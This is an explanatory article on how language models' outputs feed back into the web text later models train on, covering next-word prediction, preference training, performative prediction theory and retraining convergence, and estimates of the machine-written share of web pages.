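# Performative feedback between language models and the human text they are trained on

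## How models learn from human text, and how their use changes it

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, most of it from the web. People then use the models to write emails, articles, school essays and product pages, and some of that writing goes back onto the web, where developers gather text for their next models. Later models therefore learn partly from text that earlier models helped to write.

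*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) defines performativity as the causal influence of a prediction on what it predicts. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes a click more likely. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, it sends drivers there, which increases the traffic. Language models raise the same issue because they predict human text, and people use them to write.

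### Predicting the next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the task with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and predicts again. A program that predicts text can thus also produce it, and without that double use there would be no loop. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but "word" will do here.)

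During pretraining, the long first stage of training, software goes through the corpus, the collected text, position by position. It compares the model's prediction with the word that actually followed and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word more probable. These adjustments are meant to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a word given probability 0.5, 2.30 for a word given 0.1, and infinite for a word given 0.

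Take a toy vocabulary of three words, "hot", "good" and "cold". The corpus contains the phrase "The soup was" ten times, and what follows is "hot" five times, "good" three times and "cold" twice. A model P then has an average loss of

−0.5 log P(hot) − 0.3 log P(good) − 0.2 log P(cold).

| Model | hot | good | cold | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even guess | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Heavy bet on the favourite | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.26 |
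| Corpus frequencies | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |

No choice of probabilities gives a lower loss than the last row. Moving a small amount of probability ε from "cold" to "good" lowers the loss by about ε × 0.3/P(good) and raises it by about ε × 0.2/P(cold). The move therefore lowers the loss overall whenever the ratio of corpus frequency to model probability is higher for "good" than for "cold". The same applies to any pair of words, so the loss can be reduced until the ratio is equal for all three. Since the frequencies and the probabilities each add up to one, that ratio must be one, which means the probabilities match the frequencies. The remaining loss of 1.03 is the entropy of the corpus, a measure of its unpredictability, which no model can remove. Any excess over it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is 0.07 for the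 even guess and 0.23 for the heavy bet.

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, show that for every context in the corpus, the unique minimiser of the cross-entropy is the true conditional distribution of the next word. They add that models do not reach this minimum in practice because the data are finite, the optimisation is imperfect and the model can express only some distributions. Even at its optimum, a neural model that represents each context with fewer numbers than the vocabulary has words may match only certain weighted combinations of the true probabilities.

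### The human generator

By the theorem, the best fit reproduces the frequencies of the corpus, whoever or whatever wrote it. Describing this as learning how people write requires a further assumption, that the corpus comes from a human generator. This generator is the process by which people produce text, treated as a probability distribution H, where H(w | c) is the chance that a person continues the context c with the word w. Learning then means bringing the model's distribution P close to H.

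This picture assumes that a single process generates the data, that the learner does not change it, and that the data could in principle single it out from rival explanations, a property called identifiability. Theoretical papers usually build these assumptions into the set-up without argument. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), for instance, treats every response as coming from a "true conditional distribution" that the model has to fit. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the standard formulation of machine learning as a whole assumes a data-generating process "impervious to any model's predictions".

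The assumption that human text comes from one process is the easiest to grant, since an average over millions of writers is still a distribution. But the average depends on whom the corpus includes. Jurafsky and Martin describe how developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's snapshots of the web, and then filter it, often favouring pages that resemble Wikipedia or books. C4, a widely used 156-billion-token corpus filtered from Common Crawl, seems to consist largely of patents, Wikipedia and news. In general, writers from the United States and other developed countries supply a disproportionate share of training text. So even a corpus with no machine text reflects only the human writing that people published and corpus builders kept, which is what H means in practice.

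### Preference training moves the model away from those frequencies

After pretraining, developers train the models most people use on instructions paired with suitable responses. Then, in preference training, human raters compare candidate responses, and developers adjust the models towards the ones the raters prefer. People may prefer responses that they would not write themselves.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives how this changes a model that has learned to predict human text perfectly. The usual objective rewards responses that raters like and penalises distance from the starting model. Its solution multiplies each starting probability by exp(k × r), where r is the reward and k the strength of the adjustment, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the starting model equals H, any reward that varies between responses moves it away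 from H. In the soup example, suppose raters give "good" a reward of 1 and the other words 0, with k = 1. The probability of "good" rises from 0.30 to 0.54, almost twice the human rate, while the other two probabilities fall from 0.50 to 0.33 and from 0.20 to 0.13. The average loss on human text rises from 1.03 to 1.15.

Real models do not start out equal to H, so preference training could in principle repair their errors. Yuan and colleagues show that this would require the reward to be highest for exactly the responses that the model underuses, and by exactly the right amounts. They looked for this pattern in three collections of human preferences and found no consistent evidence of it. They also trained two open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on replies that people had written and voted on in online forums. Giving more weight to popular replies lowered the probability that the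 models assigned to unseen human replies, compared with equal weighting. Favouring unpopular replies or assigning the same weights at random also lowered it. The loss therefore comes from the unequal weighting itself, regardless of which replies raters prefer.

Evidence from outside that set-up supports the same conclusion, though the effects are modest. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled the responses of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how well models predicted them. Pretrained models did better than their instruction-tuned and reasoning versions in almost every direct comparison, by an average of 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations respectively. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in generation 3.5. Choices in a laboratory task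 differ considerably from prose on the web. Further training also does not have to make models less human-like, since a model that the researchers had tuned on human experimental data improved on new tasks.

The shift is easier to see in vocabulary. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had a pretrained Llama model and a further-trained version of it continue the same medical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the pretrained model's continuations and 51.4 times in the further-trained model's. The two models differ in more than preference training, so Juzek and Ward also asked people to choose between pairs of abstracts that differed in how many such words they contained. People chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. This preference is slight, and quality checks removed nearly half the ratings,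 but training on many comparisons can turn a slight preference among raters into a consistent pattern in the model's writing.

Preference training may also narrow the range of what a model writes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked the open Olmo 3 models through their training stages and found that the loss of variety depends on the training data as well as the method. This narrowing does not always happen. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the human text it should match.

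### One round of the loop

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the theory, describes the feedback as two alternating steps: someone optimises a model, and its deployment then shifts the data. For language models, it helps to include data collection as well. In retraining round t, developers gather a corpus, train a model Pₜ on it and release it to the public. They then gather text for round t + 1 from the web as it is after Pₜ's release. The text can change in four ways between the two collections.

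People and automated services post what a language model produces, which is the most obvious way its use changes the text available for training. The machine share, λ, is the fraction of new training text that models generated.

People also write with a model drafting, suggesting or editing part of the text, and the result carries some of the model's habits under a human name. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites two 2024 experiments on the effects of such assistance. Doshi and Hauser found that help from a model could raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike. Padmakumar and He found less diverse content in essays that people wrote with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Different models can shift word use in opposite directions. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken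 communication* (2024, since updated) compared human writing with revisions by successive GPT models. GPT-3.5 overused "delve" more strongly than any other word, but GPT-5 used it less often in scientific preprints than the human authors did.

A third possibility is that people's language changes even when they speak or write without a model. Someone who has read "delve" in a hundred abstracts may start to use it unprompted. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) suggests that models may influence even people who never use them, and notes that the language people use now, including these habits, becomes future training data. The paper raises this as a plausible concern but does not measure it.

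Finally, people may publish less, or choose differently what to publish. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls the general pattern a sampling feedback loop, in which decisions change the relative sizes of the groups that supply the next data. In extreme cases, a group drops out of the training data. For text, Jurafsky and Martin note a sharp increase in the number of websites whose operators tell language model developers not to collect their pages. These refusals remove text from the corpus without changing how people write, and they aren't evidence that people write less. People also select, or curate, model text before it reaches the web, for example when someone asks for five drafts and posts the best one.

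### The mixture, and the question of H

The simplest way to write down the next round's data is as a mixture:

new corpus = (1 − λ) × human text + λ × model text.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, combines this with the result about cross-entropy. Since the best fit returns the frequencies of its corpus, the next pretrained model is the mixture itself:

Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)H + λPₜ.

Suppose that λ is 0.3 and that the deployed Pₜ is the soup model after preference training, with probabilities of 0.33 for "hot", 0.54 for "good" and 0.13 for "cold". The new corpus then has "hot" at 0.45, "good" at 0.37 and "cold" at 0.18. The next model will learn to produce "good" more often than people do even before preference training, which can then raise its probability further. If Pₜ were equal to H, the mixture would also equal H for any value of λ. In this idealised calculation, machine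 text changes the corpus only because the model's distribution differs from the human one. With finite samples, however, even a well-fitted model loses rare content over repeated rounds, which is the start of what researchers call model collapse. The formula also fits assisted text badly, since a paragraph planned by a person and phrased by a model belongs to neither term.

In Hardt's equation, λ may vary from round to round, but H is fixed. H represents a source of human text whose frequencies stay the same however strong the model's influence becomes, and it draws retraining back towards human text. Posting model text changes only λ. A shift in the language people use without a model's help changes H itself, and a shift in what people publish changes the part of H that reaches the corpus. In either case, the equation must replace H with an Hₜ that depends on the models already deployed.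 Human language also changes through slang, news and fashion, so *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) separates the change that a deployed model causes from the drift that would have happened anyway. Drift alone gives developers a reason to collect newer text, but if models cause the change, newer text also reflects their influence.

The central question is therefore whether H stays fixed when models are in use, and corpus frequencies alone are not enough to answer it. A web with 30% model text and unchanged human writers would produce the values 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, but so could a web with no model text whose writers had picked up the model's more frequent use of "good".

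## The theory of predictions that change what they predict

Economists argued about this problem long before language models existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a co-founder of game theory, claimed that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, his reason was that a forecast published with enough authority causes economic activity that changes the outcome. For example, if many people believe a forecast of a sugar shortage, they may buy enough sugar to cause one.

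### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Two replies appeared in 1954, one by Grunberg and Modigliani on prices (*The Predictability of Social Events*) and one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which a forecaster keeps secret, from public ones, which can alter events. They asked whether a public prediction could change people's behaviour and still come true.

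Suppose that a candidate would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but that some voters like to back a winner, so each point above 50% in a published forecast adds 0.2 points to her share. A pollster who publishes 55% will be wrong, because the candidate will then win 56%. If the pollster publishes 56.25% instead, her share rises by 1.25 points and matches the forecast.

Under quite general conditions, at least one forecast matches the result that follows its publication. Let R(p) be the result that follows a published forecast p, with both between 0 and 1. The difference R(p) − p is then at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the difference must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast matches its own result. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of R. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this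 conclusion to forecasts of many quantities at once.

The argument fails if reactions to the forecast are discontinuous. If everyone avoids a bar when it is forecast to be at least half full, and everyone goes when the forecast is lower, every possible forecast is wrong. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some later authors thought the 1954 result would rarely apply because continuous reactions were so unrealistic. Continuity is more plausible for the language of millions of writers, since people who change their habits abruptly but at different moments still produce a smooth average. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

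A forecaster also has to find the fixed point. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this requires knowing R, including how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist that nobody discovers. Trial and error does not always help. Suppose that drivers avoid a road when a navigation service announces delays, so that the actual delay is 30 minutes minus the announced one. An announcement of 15 minutes would come true. But a service that starts by announcing 10 minutes, and then always announces the last delay it measured, will alternate between 10 and 20 forever. Developers who retrain a model on the latest data follow the same procedure.

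### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning and founded the field. It replaced the single forecast with a model that has parameters θ, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Its central concept is the distribution map D, a function that takes a model θ and gives D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying it. The map covers any mechanism, whether people click on what a site shows them, game a credit score or copy a phrase. In its original form, however, the map treats the deployed model as the only cause of change, and the same model must lead to the same data distribution whenever someone deploys it.

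The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ).

Ordinary training holds the data fixed and varies the model. In performative risk, θ appears twice because changing the model also changes the data used to judge it. Two standards that coincide in ordinary machine learning can therefore differ. A performatively stable model is the best fit to D(θ), the data that follow its own deployment, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models when each is judged on its own data.

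Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias shifts with the prediction. In a version with clicks, one type of visitor clicks with probability 0.70 + 0.2θ, and the model predicts 0.50 + θ. A second type clicks with probability 0.30 − 0.2θ, and the model predicts 0.50 − θ. Training sets θ to minimise the squared error.

| Model | θ | Predicted clicks | Actual clicks | Average squared error |
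|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit before deployment | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model overstates the click rate but has a lower error than the stable model, whose prediction matches the outcome exactly. The optimal model's exaggerated prediction pushes the click rate further from 50%, which makes clicks easier to predict and lowers its error by more than the inaccuracy raises it. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* likewise explains that a prediction can score better by being more accurate or by making the outcome more predictable.

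A developer can test for stability by collecting new data, retraining and checking whether the new model does better than the deployed one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because data collected after deployment give no reason to doubt them. Such models can still cause harm. In an example from *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Matching predictions to outcomes is a weak standard even in theory. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that predicted probabilities can agree with the actual frequencies across all subgroups even when the model has the highest possible performative risk. A language model's close fit to text written after its release is therefore no evidence that people would have written the same text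 without it.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues call the retraining procedure repeated risk minimisation. In each round, the developer finds the model with the lowest average loss on the data that followed the previous deployment:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises average loss on data from D(θₜ).

Their main theorem gives conditions under which this procedure reaches a stable model. It relies on three quantities:

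- Sensitivity, s, limits how strongly the data respond. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the data that follow their deployment differ by at most s × d. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. The loss must be shaped like a bowl with no flat stretches, so that it has a single lowest point and rises at a guaranteed rate on every side.
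- Joint smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

If s < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. Suppose two deployed models are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most s × d, so at any given θ the slopes of their loss curves differ by at most β × s × d. Each curve bends upwards at a rate of at least γ, so the retrained models, which are at the curves' lowest points, are at most (sβ/γ) × d apart. Since sβ/γ is below one, each round of retraining brings the two models closer together. If one of them is the stable model, the other's distance from it shrinks to at most sβ/γ of its previous value each round.

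A video site's forecasts make a simple case. Suppose that visitors would watch a clip for 10 minutes without promotion, and that each minute of predicted watch time earns the clip a better position and adds b minutes of actual viewing. The number b is the feedback strength, which measures how far the next data move towards the deployed model's predictions. A deployed prediction θ then leads to a watch time of 10 + bθ. With squared error, the best new prediction is simply the watch time observed, so

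θₜ₊₁ = 10 + bθₜ.

The stable prediction is 10/(1 − b), and each round multiplies the distance from it by b. The sensitivity is |b|. The squared error (y − θ)² has slope 2(θ − y) with respect to θ, so γ and β are both 2. The theorem therefore requires |b| < 1.

| Feedback strength | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 20 |
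| b = 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 27.1 | 34.4 | 100 |
| b = 1.5 | 10 | 25 | 47.5 | 81.3 | grows without limit |

Feedback can be harmful even when retraining converges. With b = 0.9, retraining settles at ten times the watch time that the clip would have had without promotion. With b = 1.5, the equation still has a fixed point, but it is at −20 minutes, an impossible watch time, and retraining moves further away from it every round. The navigation service corresponds to b = −1, which is exactly on the boundary of convergence.

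Perdomo and colleagues construct examples showing that retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions is dropped. Without strong convexity, it can fail however weakly the data respond to the model. If the loss is a straight line in θ and θ must lie between −1 and 1, the best value is always at one end. A tiny change in the data can tilt the line the other way, so retraining can jump between −1 and 1 indefinitely. When all three conditions hold and the loss also changes at a rate of at most L as the data change, every stable model lies within a distance of 2Ls/γ of every optimal one, so stable and optimal models are close together when feedback is weak.

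The threshold is stricter than necessary for many problems. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained a default-risk model on 18,357 real credit records, while simulated applicants altered three of their features, such as the number of open credit lines, to appear safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly. A variant that updates the model by one small step per round also converged for weak responses, even though none of the sensitivities tested met the theoretical threshold for that variant. A formula generated the applicants' reactions, so the experiment tested the mathematics of retraining and provided no evidence about how real people respond.

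The requirement is also looser when part of the data does not depend on the model. Lee and Zrnic show that if this part always has a weight of at least α, retraining converges when (1 − α)s < γ/β. If it makes up half of the data, the other half can respond to the model up to twice as strongly.

### When people respond gradually

In this framework, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes, the world reacts to every model as if it were the first one deployed. This describes language poorly, because someone who picked up a phrase from last year's model will not drop it on the day a new one comes out.

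*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which determines the new data distribution from both the current model and the previous distribution. If developers keep the same model in place and the map is not too sensitive, the distribution gradually settles. An outcome is stable when the distribution no longer changes under the model and the model is the best fit to that distribution.

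Memory, where new outcomes depend partly on old ones, can make retraining diverge when it would otherwise converge. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the new outcome equals 1 + s × the old outcome + s × the prediction. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the old outcome, so their combined effect is 2s × the old outcome. With s = 0.4, predictions converge to 5. With s = 0.6, they grow without limit, but would converge to 2.5 if the old outcome had no direct effect. The general condition for convergence becomes s(1 + β/γ) < 1. When β equals γ, as with squared error, the limit on sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.5.

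Other kinds of memory only slow the process down. Brown and colleagues also describe a population in which a fixed share responds to the new model each round while the rest of the distribution stays as it was. If that share is 20% in the video example with b = 0.5, the distance to the stable prediction shrinks by 10% per round instead of 50%, so retraining needs 22 rounds rather than 4 to cover nine-tenths of the way. The stable prediction remains 20 minutes. One round after a change in the model, the data have moved by only 0.1 minutes for each minute of change in the prediction, although the eventual effect is five times as large. A study of how people's language changes shortly after a model's release could underestimate the long-run effect for the same reason.

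Different groups may also respond at different speeds. Brown and colleagues repeated the credit simulation with three groups of applicants, one reacting to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. When applicants responded weakly or moderately, the model became accurate long before its parameters stopped changing, so accurate predictions do not show that the loop has settled. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received about 2.4% more favourable predictions than the slowest, but the difference then disappeared.

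These results assume a transition map that stays the same over time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify in practice that such a map exists, let alone measure how sensitive it is, and they advise reading their guarantees as conditional statements. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) avoids this assumption by letting the data depend in any way on the full history of deployed models.

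### Strong feedback and the part that stays fixed

The theorems so far require weak feedback. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt considers the case where a model's influence is large but part of the outcome, which he calls the stable signal, does not depend on the model at all. This signal might be quality in the case of a video, and for text it would be a fixed human generator, if one exists.

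Let f(x) be the prediction for an item x, such as a particular clip. Hardt assumes that deploying f leads to an average outcome of a(x) + b × f(x), where a(x) is the stable part. Retraining with squared error then gives

fₜ₊₁ = a + b fₜ,

which is the video example for many clips at once. Mathematicians call an update of this form, a constant plus a multiple, affine. The fixed point is a/(1 − b). Deployment may also change how often each clip appears in the data without affecting the result, as long as no clip disappears altogether, because the best prediction for each clip depends only on that clip's outcomes. The same update applies to cross-entropy if a model's scores, before their conversion into probabilities, influence the scores behind people's choices in this linear way. The mixture of human and model text in the first section is affine as well, with (1 − λ)H as the constant and λ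 as the multiple.

When b is greater than one, Hardt adds a penalty of δ × f(x)² to the loss, which discourages large predictions. Statisticians usually apply such a penalty, known as regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it dampens the feedback, because the update becomes

fₜ₊₁ = (a + b fₜ)/(1 + δ).

Retraining now converges whenever the size of b is below 1 + δ, and a developer can choose δ as large as necessary. For the clip with b = 1.5, whose watch time grew without limit, setting δ = 1 gives predictions of 10, 12.5, 14.4 and so on towards 20. A second clip with a stable part of 5 ends at 10, so the two clips keep their ranking and their ratio. But their absolute values are wrong, since a prediction of 20 minutes leads to a watch time of 40. Hardt acknowledges that the penalty preserves only the direction of the stable signal.

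Even the ranking is preserved only if the feedback is equally strong for every item. Hardt lets b vary and finds that each prediction settles at a(x)/(1 + δ − b(x)). With no penalty, a clip with a stable part of 10 and no feedback settles at 10, while a clip with a stable part of 6 and a feedback strength of 0.5 settles at 12, which reverses their order. Feedback in language is probably uneven in this way, since people may pick up a conspicuous word like "delve" from a model without changing how often they use "the".

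If only the relative size of predictions matters, as it does when a site ranks clips, the developer can instead rescale all predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment. The model's contribution to the next data then cannot grow from round to round, while the stable signal keeps adding the same amount in the same direction. Hardt proves that each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most b/(A + b), where φ is the angle between the vector of all predictions and the stable signal, and A > 0 is the strength of that signal. This factor is below one for positive feedback of any strength.

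The convergence can be slow. If the feedback is nine times as strong as the signal and the predictions start at a right angle to the signal, the bound still allows an angle of 38 degrees between them after ten rounds and 5 degrees after thirty. The proof assumes that the predictions do not start exactly opposite the signal and that feedback is equally strong in every direction. Hardt extends the proof to some forms of uneven feedback, provided they do not change the direction of the stable signal.

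### Estimating feedback strength from two rounds

In the simple affine model, a developer can calculate the feedback strength without waiting for convergence. The stable part is the same in every round, so it cancels out when one subtracts consecutive updates:

fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁ = b (fₜ₊₁ − fₜ).

Three consecutive models are therefore enough to calculate b and the stable part. With predictions of 10, 15 and 17.5 minutes, the changes are 5 and 2.5, so b = 0.5. The stable part is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10, and the stable prediction is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. For many items at once, Hardt projects the second set of changes onto the first. If there is a penalty, he multiplies the resulting ratio by 1 + δ. The calculation works even if retraining would diverge. For example, predictions of 10, 25 and 47.5 give b = 1.5 and again a stable part of 10.

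If such a calculation worked for text, developers could separate human language from their models' influence on it. Its weakness is that it attributes all change to the model. When the stable part also changes from aₜ to aₜ₊₁, the equation becomes

fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁ = b (fₜ₊₁ − fₜ) + (aₜ₊₁ − aₜ).

Suppose the true feedback strength is 0.5, but tastes change between the two updates and raise the stable part from 10 to 12. The predictions are then 10, 15 and 19.5, with changes of 5 and 4.5. The calculation gives b = 0.9 and a stable prediction of 60 minutes, but the correct value for the new tastes is 24. The mistake can't be detected from the three predictions alone, because each of the following explanations fits them perfectly.

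| Feedback strength | Stable part, first update | Stable part, second update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 19.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 6 |

In the first row the model has no influence and tastes account for the whole change, while in the last row tastes do not change. More rounds do not help if the stable part can change each time, because each new observation adds a new unknown. If the strength of the feedback also varies over time, that adds another. Hardt concludes that an analyst can then no longer isolate the feedback from consecutive changes without further restrictions on how the stable part and the feedback evolve. In practice, the analyst would need outside information about one of them, for example from people who had no contact with the model.

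Drift disrupts convergence less than it disrupts measurement. Hardt shows that if the feedback always stays below 1 + δ by some margin, the influence of the starting model fades at a steady rate, even if the environment never settles. Two developers who began with very different models would end up with nearly identical ones, though both models would keep changing as the environment changed.

### Which assumptions language models break

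A large language model is a neural network, and its loss is not convex in its parameters. The loss can have many low points of different depths, and which one training reaches may depend on where it starts. The guarantee of Perdomo and colleagues therefore does not apply, but retraining may still converge.

Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of sensitivity for neural networks, because two networks with very different parameters can produce the same text. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) describes a line of work in which the data depend on a model's predictions rather than its parameters, and calls this more realistic. Hardt likewise works mostly with predictions, which avoids the problem of non-convexity, but he then has to assume that every round of training finds the best possible prediction for every context, which real training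 does not do.

The earlier theorem weakens when a developer sees only a finite sample from each round. The version for this case in Perdomo and colleagues halves the permitted sensitivity and requires a sample that grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten features and a tolerance that calls for a factor of ten per feature, each round would need on the order of ten billion examples. This is a worst-case figure, and models often learn from far less, but the formal guarantee still covers little for text, where the number of possible contexts is practically unlimited.

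Nobody knows the distribution map for language either. Retraining doesn't require it, which is the main advantage of retraining over the 1954 forecasters' method, which required knowing R. But without the map, a developer cannot check in advance whether the sensitivity is low enough. Finding an optimal model is harder still because, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, it usually requires exploring the entire map. For language, that would mean releasing very different models to the public and observing how people's writing changed after each.

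The basic theory covers one model from one developer, but people now read and write with competing models from many companies. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions in which several decision-makers retrain at the same time on data that respond to all of them, and in which retraining converges under suitable conditions. The affine example shows why feedback that looks weak to each company may still be strong in total. Suppose that two developers train on the same web text, and that each model alone has a feedback strength of 0.6. Both learn the same frequencies, so their effects add up to 1.2 and retraining diverges, although either model alone would have converged. If the developers release models at different times, each will also see changes in the text that its own model did not cause. A developer using the two-round calculation could not then distinguish a competitor's influence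 from a change in human taste.

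## How much text on the web is written by models

The machine share λ in the mixture equation depends first on how much machine text the web contains. Web pages carry no reliable record of who or what wrote them, so researchers can only estimate this amount. Four studies published in 2026 put the share at about 10%, 24%, 35% and 50%. These estimates differ partly because the studies counted different kinds of pages.

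### Sampling pages and running a detector

Nobody has a list of every page on the web, so researchers sample from archives. Common Crawl publishes an index of every page in each of its snapshots, and researchers can sample randomly from it. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old versions of web pages, records when it first captured each address, which helps researchers find pages that were new at a given time.

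A random sample of all pages online at one date measures the stock, and a sample of pages that first appeared in a given period measures the flow. Machine text makes up a smaller share of the stock than of the flow, because the stock includes many pages that people wrote before capable models existed.

Researchers then run each page through a detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether a model wrote the text. Most of these studies use a version of Pangram, a language model trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. The free version, Open Pangram, scores a text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-written). Another detector, Binoculars, needs no labelled examples. It measures how unpredictable a text is to one language model, relative to how unpredictable another model's word choices are to the first. Machine text tends to score low on this ratio, but so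 does human text that models have memorised. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found that its Binoculars-based system classified an online Bible as machine-written.

Detectors are unreliable on very short texts, so most studies exclude short pages. Their figures therefore say little about individual posts and comments.

### Correcting for the detector's errors

A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human-written pages that it flags by mistake. The pages it flags include both kinds:

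flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

If a detector flags 12% of pages, with a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 60%, the true share of model-written pages is (0.12 − 0.01)/(0.60 − 0.01), or about 19%. Out of 1,000 pages, models wrote about 186. The detector catches 112 of these and wrongly flags 8 of the 814 human pages, for a total of 120. With other error rates, the true share can be quite different even if the detector still flags 12%.

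| Flagged | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1% | 60% | 19% |
| 12% | 1% | 90% | 12% |
| 12% | 5% | 60% | 13% |
| 12% | 5% | 90% | 8% |

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured their detectors' false-positive rates on pages that Common Crawl had captured before 2022, counting every flag as an error. Open Pangram, which they had set to flag 1% of the human texts in a benchmark collection, flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them. To check that the old pages did not contain early machine text, the researchers ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of them. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

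Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires text that a model is known to have written. Visokay and colleagues took such text from benchmark collections. Open Pangram detected between 66% and 100% of the English texts that models had written or edited, depending on the collection, but only 36% of the texts in other languages. Including texts from the collection on which Pangram's developer had trained the detector would have raised its measured sensitivity to fully machine-written English from 73% to 90% and lowered the estimated prevalence by about a fifth.

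Benchmark results may not carry over to the web. Binoculars, the second detector in the study, caught between 34% and 73% of the English machine text in benchmarks, but it flagged only 8–13% of the recent web pages that Open Pangram flagged. Most of the evidence for the corrected estimate therefore comes from Open Pangram.

### A quarter of crawlable pages

Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026, including only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, a measure of how many well-linked sites link to a site, and sampled from every tier. They classed a page as machine text if a model had written or edited it. For each type of page, defined by tier, language, length and domain ending, they used a statistical model to estimate the share of machine text and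 the detectors' error rates together. They then weighted these estimates by the number of pages of each type in the snapshot.

By this measure, 23.6% of pages contained machine text in August 2026. The share had risen by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Machine text was most common on the least-linked sites, at 27.5% of pages, compared with 11.6% in the most-linked tier. That top tier contains a few hundred sites, such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's, while the lowest tiers include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. The two lowest tiers hold 70.5% of pages and account for 78.8% of the increase in machine text since late 2021. Machine text was also more common on English pages (32.8%) than on pages with no English (17.0%), and on .com sites (29.5%) than on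 .edu and .gov sites (about 6% each). Most of these differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the mix of pages in each group.

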